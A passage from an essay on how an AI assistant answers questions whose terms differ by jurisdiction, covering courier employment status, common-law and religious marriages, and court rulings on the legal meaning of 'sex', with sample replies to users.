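The drivers did not win employee status. Pigott (2021), in *An Uber assessment*, describes them as "non-employee workers" and warns that some people in the gig economy won't qualify even for that status. An assistant that summarises the case as "Uber drivers are employees" would therefore wrongly imply that they have rights such as redundancy pay.

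A courier may have a weaker case than a driver. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Deliveroo riders in north London had no employment relationship with the company for trade union rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. The riders were almost entirely free to send a substitute, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to do the work personally. The ruling did not decide a minimum wage claim, but the definition of "worker" also requires personal work, so a London courier's rights may depend on whether they can really send someone else to make the deliveries.

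The answer also varies between British statutes. Tax law recognises only employed and self-employed people, so an Uber driver can be a worker for holiday pay and self-employed for income tax. The Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination, defines employment more broadly, to include a "contract personally to do work". Someone who is not an employee under the 1996 Act can therefore be one under the Equality Act.

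An employee normally needs two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 is due to reduce this to six months on January 1, 2027. Littler's *UK Employment Status Shake-Up Proposed* counts this change among the Act's headline reforms. In October 2026 the government also opened a consultation on employment status, *Make Work Pay* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026). Law360's *UK Seeks To Make Worker Status Harder To Deny* reports that the proposals would make it harder for companies to argue that their workforce is self-employed. A courier can't yet rely on these proposals.

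#### Los Angeles

California law starts by presuming that someone who works for pay is an employee. The state's Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Dynamex Operations West v. Superior Court* (2018), a case about delivery drivers, and the Legislature later wrote it into section 2775 of the Labor Code. To overcome the presumption, a company must pass all three parts of what lawyers call the ABC test:

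- **A:** The person is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in practice.
- **B:** The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- **C:** The person customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

A plumber who fixes a sink at a courier firm's office would probably be an independent contractor. The firm's couriers would not, because delivery is the firm's usual business and they would therefore fail part B.

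Most app-based couriers fall under an exception that California voters approved in November 2020 through Proposition 22. Under section 7451 of the Business and Professions Code, an app-based driver is an independent contractor as long as the company does not set their hours, require them to accept particular jobs, or stop them from working for rival apps or in another occupation. The California Supreme Court upheld the section in *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024).

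The legal definition of "app-based driver" includes couriers who deliver by bicycle, on public transport or on foot. An assistant that read "driver" in its ordinary sense would apply the ABC test to a cyclist and wrongly conclude that they were an employee.

Proposition 22 gives these couriers some benefits in place of employee rights. For example, the company must ensure that they earn at least 120 per cent of the local minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting an order and completing it. Unlike an Uber driver in London, a courier in Los Angeles can't count the wait between trips. A courier whose company sets fixed shifts is outside the exception and is probably an employee under the ABC test.

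#### The US federal test in December 2026

Federal law protects the Los Angeles courier separately. The Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA) requires a national minimum wage and overtime pay for employees. Courts decide who is an employee by looking at "economic reality", meaning whether someone depends on the company for work or is in business for themselves. The Department of Labor publishes rules on how it interprets the test and has replaced them more than once since 2021.

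The 2024 version took effect on March 11 of that year. It lists six factors, including the company's control, the worker's skill, and how permanent the relationship is, and none of them is decisive. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* explains the factors to businesses. The Department later stopped using this version in its own investigations, but Taft's *Agency Update* notes that the rule "technically remains in place." Workers who sue a company themselves can still cite it.

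On November 19, 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced a replacement, which takes effect on January 22, 2027. It gives special weight to two "core" factors: control over the work, and the worker's chance to make a profit or loss through their own initiative or investment. Skill, permanence and whether the work is part of an integrated unit of production can also count. The two sides' actual practice matters more than what their contract would allow. The rule includes 14 examples, and the Department added one about digital platform workers after reading more than 16,000 comments.

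An assistant that searches for the federal test in December 2026 will probably find this announcement first, and could easily present the new rule as if it already applied. It should give the January date and say that the 2024 rule remains in place until then.

Neither rule guarantees a particular result in court. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to decide what an ambiguous federal statute means without deferring to an agency. Juries also find the test difficult. In a Philadelphia case about UberBlack drivers, two juries in 2024 failed to agree on whether the drivers were employees.

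The new rule covers the FLSA and two other federal statutes, one on family leave and one on farm workers. It doesn't change tax law or override state law. The U.S. Department of Labor likewise noted in its guidance on the 2024 rule that the tax code and the National Labor Relations Act, which protects union activity, have their own tests. A courier could therefore be a contractor under Proposition 22 and an employee under the FLSA for the same delivery.

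#### Madrid and the EU directive

Spain's Supreme Court ruled in September 2020 that a courier for the delivery app Glovo was an employee. The government, unions and employers' organisations then agreed on a law that turned the ruling into a general presumption. *Ley 12/2021, de 28 de septiembre* (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2021) presumes that people who deliver goods for pay are employees if the company organises, directs and controls the work, even indirectly or implicitly, through an algorithm on a digital platform. The preamble explains that a courier can be less free than they appear, for instance if turning down work leads to fewer orders later.

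An earlier form of the "Rider Law", as Spaniards call it, had been in force since August 2021. *Cronología de cinco años de la 'Ley Rider'* (Olías, 2026) credits the law with markedly reducing abuses, after years of fines and threats of prison for executives. Not all companies complied at once. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines. A courier can therefore legally be an employee while the company still treats them as self-employed.

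The European Union now requires a similar presumption for platform work in general, including ride-hailing and cleaning. Under Article 5 of the Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, national law must presume an employment relationship where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

The Directive does not give "employee" a single European meaning. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* explains that earlier drafts contained an EU-wide presumption, but the final text requires each country to create one based on its own concept of employment. Countries don't have to apply it in tax, criminal or social security cases. If a contract began before December 2, 2026, the Directive's presumption covers only the period from that date.

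That was also the deadline for governments to bring their laws into line. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline.

An assistant that told a courier in Berlin "EU law now presumes that you are an employee" would be wrong, because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law. National courts must still read existing law consistently with the directive as far as they can. The courier might still be an employee, but would have to show it under German law.

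Spain missed the deadline too, but this matters less to a courier in Madrid, who has had the presumption since 2021. It matters more to someone who finds cleaning jobs through an app, because the Rider Law covers only deliveries. RTVE's *Trabajo lanza una consulta pública* (2026) reports that in August the labour ministry began consulting on extending the law to all digital platforms. Until that happens, the cleaner must rely on Spain's general test for employment.

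Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that unions have warned that some countries plan to weaken their labour laws. Under Article 26, the Directive is not a valid reason for reducing the protection platform workers already have.

In the Directive, a "platform worker" is someone who has, or whom the law treats as having, an employment relationship. Its term for everyone who does the work, including the self-employed, is "person performing platform work". In London, calling a courier a "worker" usually implies that they are not an employee. An assistant that used the British sense to explain the Directive would wrongly suggest that platform workers are not employees.

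#### Which rights follow

The table lists the main rights that come with each status. Some have further conditions, such as a minimum length of service.

| Place and status | Main rights |
|---|---|
| London, worker but not employee | Minimum wage, 5.6 weeks' paid holiday a year, rest breaks |
| London, employee | The rights of a worker, plus redundancy pay and protection from unfair dismissal |
| Los Angeles, app-based contractor | Minimum earnings between accepting and completing an order, accident insurance, and a health insurance subsidy for those who average at least 15 such hours a week |
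| Los Angeles, employee under state law | State or city minimum wage, overtime, paid sick leave, unemployment insurance |
| Los Angeles, employee under the FLSA | Federal minimum wage, and overtime after 40 hours a week |
| Madrid, employee | Minimum wage, 30 calendar days' paid holiday a year, compensation for unfair dismissal, social security cover |

Because the packages of rights differ so much, a courier often needs to know about one right more than their status. Someone in London who wants paid holiday could ask whether they are an employee, be told "no", and never learn that people with worker status also have that right.

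#### Two answers for the courier

Suppose the courier mentions delivering for a food app in Los Angeles. The assistant might reply:

> You probably aren't an employee under California law. If you choose your own hours and can turn down orders, Proposition 22 (section 7451 of the Business and Professions Code) normally makes you an independent contractor, even if you deliver by bike. You should still receive accident insurance and guaranteed minimum earnings for the time between accepting an order and completing it. If the company sets your shifts, you may well be an employee. This is the law as of December 2026, and it doesn't decide your status for federal wage law or tax. If you've been injured or think the company owes you money, it's worth contacting the state Labor Commissioner or an employment lawyer soon, because claims have deadlines.

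The answer mentions the bike because the courier may otherwise assume that a rule about drivers doesn't apply to them. It also addresses whether the company sets the shifts, because that fact is the most likely to change the result.

If the courier gives no location, a wrong guess could cost them months of holiday pay, so under the expected-cost rule it is better to ask:

> It depends mainly on where you work and how much the company controls what you do. A contract that calls you self-employed doesn't usually settle the question. Which country or US state do you normally work in? Does the company set your hours, and can you send someone else to do your deliveries? Even if you aren't an employee, you may have a right to minimum pay or paid holiday.

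As with the remote worker in Lisbon, the assistant asks where the courier normally works. The questions about hours and substitutes would help in any of the three cities, and the last sentence gives the courier a reason to reply.

### Marriage

A couple's marital status usually depends on something they did years ago, perhaps in another country, whereas a courier's employment status depends on how they work today. Each authority the couple deals with may also give what they did a different legal effect.

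#### Living together in England and Wales

The law in England and Wales does not recognise "common-law marriage", but many people there believe that couples gain this status by living together for long enough. In British Social Attitudes survey results released in 2019, 46 per cent of people in England and Wales held this belief, almost unchanged from 47 per cent in 2005. Only 41 per cent correctly said that cohabiting couples are not in a common-law marriage. The belief was more common in households with children, at 55 per cent, and these families often have the most to lose.

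An assistant that used "common-law wife" as nearly half the public understands it would confirm a legal mistake.

The mistake matters most when a partner dies or the couple separate. If someone dies without a will, their unmarried partner inherits nothing automatically. A partner who lived with them as a couple for the previous two years can ask a court for money from the estate under the Inheritance (Provision for Family and Dependants) Act 1975. They normally have to apply within six months of the court authorising someone to administer the estate. On separation, an unmarried partner can't claim maintenance or a share of the other's pension as a spouse could on divorce.

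Scottish law allows cohabitants to make limited financial claims when they separate, so an assistant should avoid describing the English position as the law "in the UK".

#### Common-law marriage in the United States

Telling an American that common-law marriage is a myth can do just as much damage. Couples can still marry this way in Colorado, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Texas, Utah and the District of Columbia. The requirements vary, and Utah requires a court or agency order to establish the marriage. In Oklahoma and Rhode Island the doctrine rests largely on court decisions, so published lists don't always agree.

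To have a common-law marriage under section 2.401 of the Texas Family Code, a couple must agree to be married, live together in the state as spouses afterwards, and tell other people that they are married. Like most tests for common-law marriage, this one doesn't require a set number of years together. Two people could share a home in Houston for 20 years without being married, while another couple might meet the test within weeks.

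A valid common-law marriage is as binding as any other, and the couple need a divorce to end it. Suppose a woman in Texas has separated from her common-law husband, and an assistant tells her that common-law marriage doesn't exist, which is true in England. She might marry someone else without getting a divorce, and the new marriage could be void.

States that have abolished common-law marriage generally still recognise those formed before the change. Pennsylvania recognises those formed on or before January 1, 2005, and South Carolina those formed before July 24, 2019. Other states usually recognise a common-law marriage that was valid where it began, and so does the IRS. A couple who entered a common-law marriage in Denver and then moved to Los Angeles are still married, even though they could not have formed one in California.

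English law generally judges a marriage's formalities by the law of the place where the marriage began. The Denver couple could therefore move to Bristol and still be legally married without ever having had a wedding, while neighbours there who had lived together for just as long would not be.

New Hampshire recognizes some couples as married only after one partner dies. If the couple lived together, acknowledged each other as spouses and had a reputation as a married couple for the three years before the death, state law treats them as having been legally married, and the survivor can inherit as a spouse.

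#### Religious-only ceremonies

A religious wedding in England can be legally valid, unlike Akhter and Khan's nikah, but the couple must normally give notice to the authorities beforehand and marry in a place and manner that the law permits. Many couples meet these requirements in a church or a registered mosque. An assistant therefore shouldn't tell someone that they are unmarried just because they had a "religious wedding". The answer depends on whether they completed the legal steps.

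Akhter and Khan's ceremony might have had a different result in New York. State law requires couples to get a marriage licence, but under section 25 of the Domestic Relations Law, failing to get one does not void a properly solemnised marriage between adults. An imam can solemnise a marriage there, so a couple who had a nikah in a New York restaurant without any paperwork could be legally married, and might not find out until one of them tried to marry someone else.

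A wedding ceremony held abroad does not always create a marriage in English law. In *Tousi v Gaydukova* (2024), the Court of Appeal considered a couple who had a ceremony at the Iranian embassy in Kyiv. The ceremony had no legal effect under Ukrainian law, so it created no marriage in England either. But the woman could still ask an English court to transfer the couple's tenancy to her, because that power also covers people who have lived together as a couple. An assistant would have helped her more by asking about her home than by asking whether she was married.

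#### Same-sex couples who cross a border

Recognition of foreign same-sex marriages has changed quickly, sometimes in one country at a time and for only one purpose. Celia Kitzinger and Sue Wilkinson married in British Columbia in 2003. In 2006 the English High Court refused to declare them married and treated them as civil partners. English law has recognised such marriages since March 2014, so the correct answer to "Are we married in England?" changed for the couple on the basis of the same wedding.

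An EU country may have to recognise a marriage that its own law does not allow. In the *Coman* case (2018), a Romanian citizen had married an American man in Brussels and wanted to bring him to live in Romania, which has no same-sex marriage. The EU Court of Justice held that "spouse" in the EU's free movement rules includes a spouse of the same sex. Romania therefore had to treat the American as a spouse when deciding whether he could live there. The ruling did not oblige it to treat the couple as married for other purposes.

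The Court went further on November 25, 2025, in a case about two men who had married in Berlin in 2018. Both were Polish citizens, and one was also German. They wanted to live in Poland as a married couple and asked officials to enter their German marriage certificate in the Polish civil register. The officials refused because Polish law doesn't provide for marriage between two men.

The Court held that the refusal breached the couple's freedom of movement and their right to respect for private and family life. EU citizens who build a family life in another member state must be able to continue it when they return home, and without recognition the couple would have had to live in Poland as unmarried people. Each country can choose how to recognise such a marriage. But Poland's only method was to copy the foreign certificate into its register, so it had to offer that to same-sex couples on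 the same terms as other couples.

The judgment did not require Poland to let same-sex couples marry there. It also relies on rights that EU law gives to people who move between member states, so it doesn't directly decide the position of a couple who have always lived in Warsaw and married on a trip to New York. An assistant would be wrong to say that "Poland now has same-sex marriage" or that Poland can ignore a marriage from Berlin. If a couple is about to visit a Polish register office, the assistant should also look up the forms and procedures that officials use today, because the judgment does not describe them.

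#### One couple, several purposes

A couple can get conflicting answers without crossing a border. The table shows how different British rules treat a couple who had a nikah in a London restaurant, never registered a marriage, and have lived together with their children ever since.

| Purpose | How the rule treats the couple |
|---|---|
| Divorce | Unmarried, so neither can ask for a divorce or the financial orders that go with one |
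| Inheritance without a will | Unmarried, although the survivor may be able to ask a court for money |
| Inheritance tax | Unmarried, so the exemption for gifts between spouses doesn't apply |
| Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes | A couple, who must normally claim together and declare both incomes |
| Bereavement Support Payment | The survivor may qualify because they lived together as a couple and have dependent children |
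| Partner visa | Unmarried partners, who may qualify if the relationship has been similar to marriage for at least two years |

Answering "you aren't married" in every case would be correct for the first three rows but could cause serious trouble in the fourth. If one partner claimed Universal Credit as a single person because an assistant had said the couple were unmarried, that partner might have to repay the money and could face a penalty.

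The benefit rules define a "couple" to include unmarried people who live together as if they were married. The legislation clearly distinguishes being part of a couple from being married, but a user filling in a form is likely to ask the assistant only, "Do I count as married?", so the assistant has to find out which form it is.

#### Two answers for the couple

Suppose someone writes, "We've lived together in Bristol for 12 years. Am I his common-law wife?" A sound answer could be:

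> No, England and Wales have no common-law marriage, however long you live together. If he died without a will, you wouldn't inherit automatically, although you might be able to ask a court for money from his estate under the Inheritance (Provision for Family and Dependants) Act 1975. For Universal Credit, though, the two of you count as a couple. The answer could change if you've lived somewhere that does recognise common-law marriage, such as Texas. If you want each other to inherit, the simplest step is for both of you to make wills. If he has already died, it's best to see a solicitor promptly, because there is a time limit for applying to the court.

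The reply corrects the mistake in its first two sentences, then covers inheritance, where the belief tends to cost people the most money. It mentions benefits because a bare "no" could lead the user to make a false benefits claim. It gives Texas only one sentence because few people in Bristol have lived there, but having lived there could reverse the answer.

Without a location, the same question calls for a provisional answer and a request for the missing facts:

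> You're probably not married if you never had a legal wedding. In most places, living together doesn't make a couple married. But a few US states, including Texas and Colorado, recognise common-law marriage, usually when a couple have agreed to be married and present themselves as married. Where have you lived together, and is this about something specific, such as a will, a benefits claim or a visa form?

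Unlike the courier, this user can get a useful answer straight away, because "probably not" is right in most of the places they might live. The assistant asks where the couple *have lived*, since a marriage that began in Colorado would still be valid after a move. It also asks why the user wants to know, because that determines whether the inheritance rule or the benefits rule applies.

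## Sex and other politically disputed definitions

"Sex" and "woman" are harder for an assistant to handle than "common-law marriage". Most people who believe in common-law marriage would be glad to learn that the law is different, but many users have firm views on what "sex" and "woman" ought to mean and may take a statement about the law as support for one side. An assistant can reduce that risk by stating what a court or government decided, for what purpose, and what it left open. Courts in Britain, the United States and Australia have all ruled on "sex" since 2020, and people often describe those rulings as broader than they are.

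### Britain: the Equality Act

The leading British case began in 2018, when the Scottish Parliament set an objective that women should make up half of a public board's non-executive members and defined "woman" to include some trans women. For Women Scotland, a feminist campaign group, challenged that definition and won in 2022, because equal opportunities law is largely a matter for the UK Parliament. The Scottish Ministers then issued guidance that relied on the Equality Act 2010, Britain's main anti-discrimination law, and treated a trans woman as a woman if she had a gender recognition certificate. The group sued again and lost in two Scottish courts, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled in its favour on April 16, 2025.

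A gender recognition certificate changes an adult's legal gender under the Gender Recognition Act 2004. Applicants must show that they have or have had gender dysphoria, have lived in their acquired gender for two years and intend to do so until death. *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (Hodge, Rose and Simler, 2025) cites a figure of 8,464 people who had obtained a certificate by June 2024. The law already treated all other trans people as having their birth sex, so the ruling changed the legal sex of only a small minority.

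The judges had to reconcile the Equality Act with the Gender Recognition Act. Under section 9(1) of the latter, a certificate holder's gender becomes the acquired gender "for all purposes", but section 9(3) makes that rule subject to other legislation. The Equality Act doesn't mention the rule. The first Scottish judge to hear the case, Lady Haldane, thought section 9 "could scarcely be clearer" and ruled for the ministers. The Supreme Court held that another statute can displace section 9(1) without doing so expressly, if its terms, context and purpose show that the certificate rule would make that statute incoherent or unworkable.

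The press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025) lists the provisions that persuaded the judges. The Equality Act protects women from pregnancy discrimination. If a gender recognition certificate changed someone's sex under the Act, a pregnant trans man who had one would legally be a man and would not be covered. Service providers would have to treat trans people with and without certificates differently, but couldn't ask who had one because that information is private. The judges saw similar problems in the rules on changing rooms, hostels, lesbian associations and women's sport.

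The Scottish appeal court had suggested that "sex" could be biological in some sections of the Equality Act and depend on a person's gender recognition certificate in others. The Supreme Court held that the word has one meaning throughout the Act. The California judges in the bumble bee case, by contrast, left open what "fish" means elsewhere in the same code.

The court says in paragraph 2 of the judgment that it is defining "woman" only as the Equality Act uses it, and that it has no role in the public argument about the meaning of gender or sex. An assistant that reports "the Supreme Court ruled that trans women aren't women" leaves out that limit. Calling the ruling a technicality would be just as misleading, because the Act governs jobs, shops, hospitals and clubs. The Act still protects trans people from discrimination on the ground of gender reassignment, and a trans woman can also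 claim sex discrimination if someone treats her badly because they perceive her to be a woman.

#### Criticism and defence

Critics of the ruling argue that Parliament meant "for all purposes" literally. The explanatory notes published with the 2004 Act give the example of a trans woman whose certificate would entitle her to protection as a woman under the Sex Discrimination Act 1975. This example fits poorly with the court's reading. But Hodge and his colleagues can't fairly be accused of overlooking such material, since their judgment explains why explanatory notes come second to the words of a statute. The 2010 Act also replaced the 1975 one, and the judges had to make sense of the newer text as a whole.

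The LGBT charity Stonewall makes a more practical complaint in *Responding to EHRC's consultation*, which is that someone with a certificate is now one sex under the Equality Act and the opposite sex under other laws. That is true. The court prized a coherent reading of the Act, and its ruling left the Act somewhat inconsistent with other statutes. Supporters of the ruling reply that organisations can finally tell what the Act requires of them. Maya Forstater of the campaign group Sex Matters described the law as clear when the regulator published its new code of practice.

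#### The regulator's code

Before the ruling, the regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), had given the opposite advice. In 2022 it told service providers that a trans person could change their legal sex, for the purposes of the Equality Act, by getting a certificate. A model trained on years of such guidance may still repeat it.

The EHRC's new code for services, public functions and associations took effect on August 5, 2026. According to Scottish Legal News' *EHRC code on single-sex spaces comes into force across Britain*, the EHRC advises that only people of the same biological sex should use a single-sex toilet, changing room or rape crisis centre. It also warns that making a trans person use the facilities for their birth sex could be discrimination in some circumstances, and presents gender-neutral facilities as an alternative. DLA Piper's *Draft Equality Act Code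 of Practice for services, public functions and associations* reports that, under the draft sent to Parliament, leaving a trans person without a facility everyone needs, such as a toilet, is very unlikely to be proportionate.

The code has less force than the Act. Baker McKenzie's *Updated EHRC Services Code now in effect* (2026) explains that courts must consider any of the code's provisions that seem relevant, but that the code doesn't apply to employment, education, premises or transport. A user who asks about toilets at work therefore needs an answer based on the Act and workplace rules, with the code as a guide to how the EHRC interprets the law.

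Several challenges were under way at the end of 2026. Three individuals and the campaign group Good Law Project had sued over the interim guidance that the EHRC published nine days after the Supreme Court's ruling. Swift (2026) rejected the claim in February in *Good Law Project Limited v Commissioner for Equality and Human Rights*. Good Law Project's *High Court rules on lawfulness of the EHRC’s interim guidance* (2026) reports as its main finding that services may lawfully let trans women use women's facilities. The law firm Weightmans replies that such accounts take part of the judge's technical reasoning out of context. An assistant should say first that the challenge failed, and then that lawyers dispute this part of the reasoning.

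In October the Court of Appeal agreed to hear the three individuals' request for permission to appeal (Good Law Project, *EHRC guidance*, 2026). A month later two trans women and a women's support service began a separate challenge to the new code (Good Law Project, *'Forced to live my life in fear'*, 2026). None of this has changed the meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act.

Northern Ireland has its own equality legislation, so someone in Belfast needs a different answer from someone in Glasgow. The Equality Commission for Northern Ireland has asked the High Court there to consider whether a biological definition of sex is compatible with EU law, parts of which still protect rights in Northern Ireland after Brexit. Good Law Project's *We’re in court fighting a ‘biological’ definition of sex* (2026) reports that the case was in court in early December.

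### The United States: three kinds of rule

American law on "sex" comes from federal statutes, presidential orders and state law, and an answer that is right about one can be wrong about another.

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender breaks Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work. The court assumed that "sex" meant biological sex and asked whether such a firing happened "because of" it. Suppose an employer keeps a worker registered female at birth who lives as a woman, but dismisses one registered male at birth who also lives as a woman. The workers differ only in their sex, so sex is one reason for the dismissal, which is enough to break Title VII even if there are other reasons. People often summarise the ruling as saying that "sex" includes gender identity, but that goes further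 than the court did.

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that defines sex as "an individual's immutable biological classification as either male or female" and says it does not include gender identity. The order tells federal agencies how to use the word in their own work, including on passports. In November 2025 the Supreme Court let the government apply the definition to new passports while a lawsuit continued. A president can't amend Title VII or a state's law by executive order, so a trans woman in California could have a driving licence marked F and a new passport marked M.

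The latest major ruling concerns school sport. West Virginia and Idaho are among 27 states that reserve girls' and women's teams for people who are biologically female. B. P. J., a transgender girl in West Virginia who had taken puberty blockers and hormones, wanted to run and throw for her school's girls' teams. She argued that the ban violated Title IX, which prohibits sex discrimination in federally funded education, and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. On June 30, 2026, a six-justice majority of the US Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.*

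Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on the ordinary meaning of "sex" in 1972, when Congress passed Title IX, and he took that meaning to be biological. B. P. J. did not seriously contest this but argued for an exception for transgender girls who had taken puberty blockers or hormones. The majority found no basis for one in the statute or its regulations. The three liberal justices disagreed with the majority about the Constitution, but Education Week (2026) reports that they too thought Title IX permits sex-based teams.

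The decision lets states exclude transgender girls from girls' teams but doesn't require them to. In the first footnote, Kavanaugh wrote that the court was not deciding whether schools may include them. Sherman and Whitehurst (2026) note in *Supreme Court upholds state laws banning transgender girls and women* that lawsuits over inclusive rules in Connecticut, California and elsewhere remain unresolved. It is therefore wrong to say that the Supreme Court banned trans girls from girls' sport, and saying so could lead a family in California to give up a place on a team that the state's rules still allow.

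*Bostock* also remains in force. The majority called it irrelevant to sport because Title VII generally requires employers to ignore sex, while the Title IX regulations allow separate teams. Justice Gorsuch, who wrote *Bostock*, joined the majority and argued that the two rulings are consistent because both read "sex" as biological. Dorf on Law's *The BPJ Majority Adopts the Bostock Dissenters' Methodology* (2026) disagrees, arguing that the majority reasoned like the justices who dissented in *Bostock*.

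### Australia: *Tickle v Giggle*

Giggle for Girls was a women-only social networking app founded by Sall Grover. Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman whose birth certificate records her as female, joined in 2021 after software approved her selfie. Grover later looked at the photograph, concluded that Tickle was male and removed her access. Tickle sued under Australia's Sex Discrimination Act 1984. Parliament had amended the Act in 2013 to add gender identity as a protected characteristic and remove the definitions of "man" and "woman".

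Justice Bromwich of the Federal Court ruled for Tickle in August 2024. He found indirect discrimination on the ground of gender identity, because Giggle's app required users to look like women registered female at birth, which disadvantaged trans women. He also rejected Giggle's argument that sex is fixed at birth, holding that sex in its ordinary meaning can change.

Grover asked the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, to hear the case. *High Court rejects Sall Grover appeal in long-running gender case* (Watson, 2026) reports that the court declined in September, which ended the litigation and left the findings of discrimination in place. As in the bumble bee case, the refusal doesn't endorse the lower court's reasoning, so an assistant shouldn't present it as a High Court ruling on what "woman" means.

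### Which sense to use outside legal questions

Many conversations about women don't involve these statutes. Someone may want a birthday toast, a summary of a leaflet or help with an argument at dinner. A developer still has to decide which sense of "woman" the assistant uses in these conversations, and could choose among three policies.

| Request | Local legal definition | Ordinary usage | Attribution, otherwise the user's sense |
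|---|---|---|---|
| From London: "Write a toast calling my friend Ana, who is trans, the funniest woman I know" | Avoids "woman" or queries it | Depends on whose usage the developer chose | Writes the toast as asked |
| From Sydney: "Summarise this leaflet arguing that only females can be women" | Corrects the leaflet | Depends on whose usage the developer chose | Summarises the argument and credits it to the leaflet's publisher |
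| From Moscow: "Is Meta an extremist organisation?" | "Yes" | "No" | Says that a Russian court has ruled it extremist, and what follows for the user |

#### The local legal definition

Supporters of the first policy can appeal to democracy. Somebody has to choose a definition, and a national parliament and its courts have a better claim to do so than a company in San Francisco. Voters can change the law, judges publish their reasons, and everyone in the country gets the same treatment.

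But the law usually doesn't offer a definition for general use, and the UK Supreme Court expressly declined to provide one. A developer who made the assistant use the court's reading of the Equality Act in poems and family news would be applying the judgment beyond the scope the judges gave it. The assistant would also have to change its language as soon as a court ruled, and decide how to describe a trans woman with a gender recognition certificate, whose legal sex differs between British statutes.

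An assistant could use legal definitions only as a tie-breaker, when speakers disagree and it has to say something. This policy would be tolerable in Britain or Australia, but it fails wherever a government writes definitions to harm its opponents. To prevent that, the developer would have to keep a list of governments whose definitions the assistant should ignore, and so make the political judgements that the policy was supposed to leave to others.

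#### Ordinary usage

Ordinary usage works well as a default in the beach wedding case, and it has the same appeal here. People talk to assistants in everyday English, and governments don't decide what everyday words mean.

Speakers of everyday English disagree about the word "sex". In a 2022 survey by the Pew Research Center, 60 per cent of US adults said that whether someone is a man or a woman depends on the sex assigned at birth, and 38 per cent said it can differ from that sex. Judges also disagree. The British court thought that, in ordinary language, the Equality Act's rules on sex discrimination could refer only to biological sex. Justice Bromwich found an ordinary meaning in which sex can change. Justice Kavanaugh considered only what the word meant in the early 1970s. They were reading different statutes, which explains some of the disagreement, but a developer can't derive a single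 worldwide usage from their conclusions.

The developer could have the assistant follow majority usage, which is roughly how language works and what dictionaries record. This is enough for most sentences, because nobody disputes what "the first woman in our family to go to university" means when the speaker is talking about her grandmother. In disputed cases, though, an assistant that enforced the majority's definition would be telling about two in five American adults that they misuse their own language. In places where the majority held the opposite view, it would be telling the other side the same thing.

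#### Attributing definitions to their sources

Under the third policy, the assistant says who uses a definition and for what purpose, and otherwise uses the word as the user does. Its main advantage is that people who disagree about the word can agree that the statement is true. Campaigners who welcome the ruling and those who want it reversed can both accept the sentence "The UK Supreme Court held that 'woman' in the Equality Act refers to biological sex." News coverage of the Australian case is a small example. Watson's report appeared on an LGBTIQ+ news site, and The Catholic Herald's *High court rejects Sall Grover’s appeal in transgender discrimination case* comes from a very different standpoint, yet both headlines state the same outcome in nearly the same words.

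An assistant can use a word in the user's sense without taking a view on the law. The UK Supreme Court ruled that a trans woman is not a woman under the Equality Act, yet in its summary of that ruling it wrote of a trans woman that "she is perceived to be a woman". Its judgment also adopted terms such as "trans woman" from the written case of the Scottish Ministers, who lost.

Many people will call this evasive. Someone who asks "Is a trans woman a woman?" wants an answer, and a list of who thinks what can look like cowardice. The charge is fair when the assistant is withholding something it knows. If the question is about the Equality Act, there is an answer, and the assistant should open with it. The non-legal question is different, because two people can agree on every fact about Ana's body, history and daily life and still disagree about whether to call her a woman. An assistant can say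 so in a few words:

> The answer is no if "woman" means someone of the female sex at birth, and yes if it means someone who lives and identifies as a woman. People disagree about which sense fits best, and I can set out the case for either.

This gives the user two definite answers and explains why there are two. The drawback is that the assistant doesn't choose between them, which will dissatisfy readers who believe that one sense is simply correct. If it did choose, one company would be deciding for hundreds of millions of people, most of whom never asked it to.

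A second worry is that an assistant which adopts each user's vocabulary will end up flattering everyone. The assistant should adopt a user's words without changing the facts it reports. A trans woman usually still has a prostate, even after genital surgery, so she may need advice about prostate cancer. The assistant should say so to her and to anyone else who asks, whichever words they use for her. It also shouldn't automatically use one user's vocabulary in a document for other readers. A hospital leaflet, for example, has to make clear to every patient who needs a test that they need it.

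No wording will satisfy everyone. Kavanaugh repeatedly wrote "biological male", which Dorf on Law criticised as taking a side. Justice Thomas argued in the same case that using language to obscure the reality of sex is to "lie to the public". An assistant can at least explain a term when it first uses it, so that readers who dislike the term still know who it refers to. For instance, it can say that a trans woman is someone registered male at birth who lives as a woman.

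### When a government defines "extremist" or "foreign agent"

Attributing a definition matters most when a government has a motive to stretch a word's meaning. In March 2022 a Moscow court found that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had engaged in extremist activity. In November 2023 Russia's Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist, although no organisation of that name exists. Russian courts have since punished people for displaying rainbow symbols.

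If a user in Moscow asks whether it is all right to wear rainbow earrings to work, the assistant should say that Russian courts treat the rainbow symbol as extremist and that the user could be arrested. Ignoring the legal definition would be dangerous for the user. But the assistant should not adopt that definition and call gay rights activists extremists itself.

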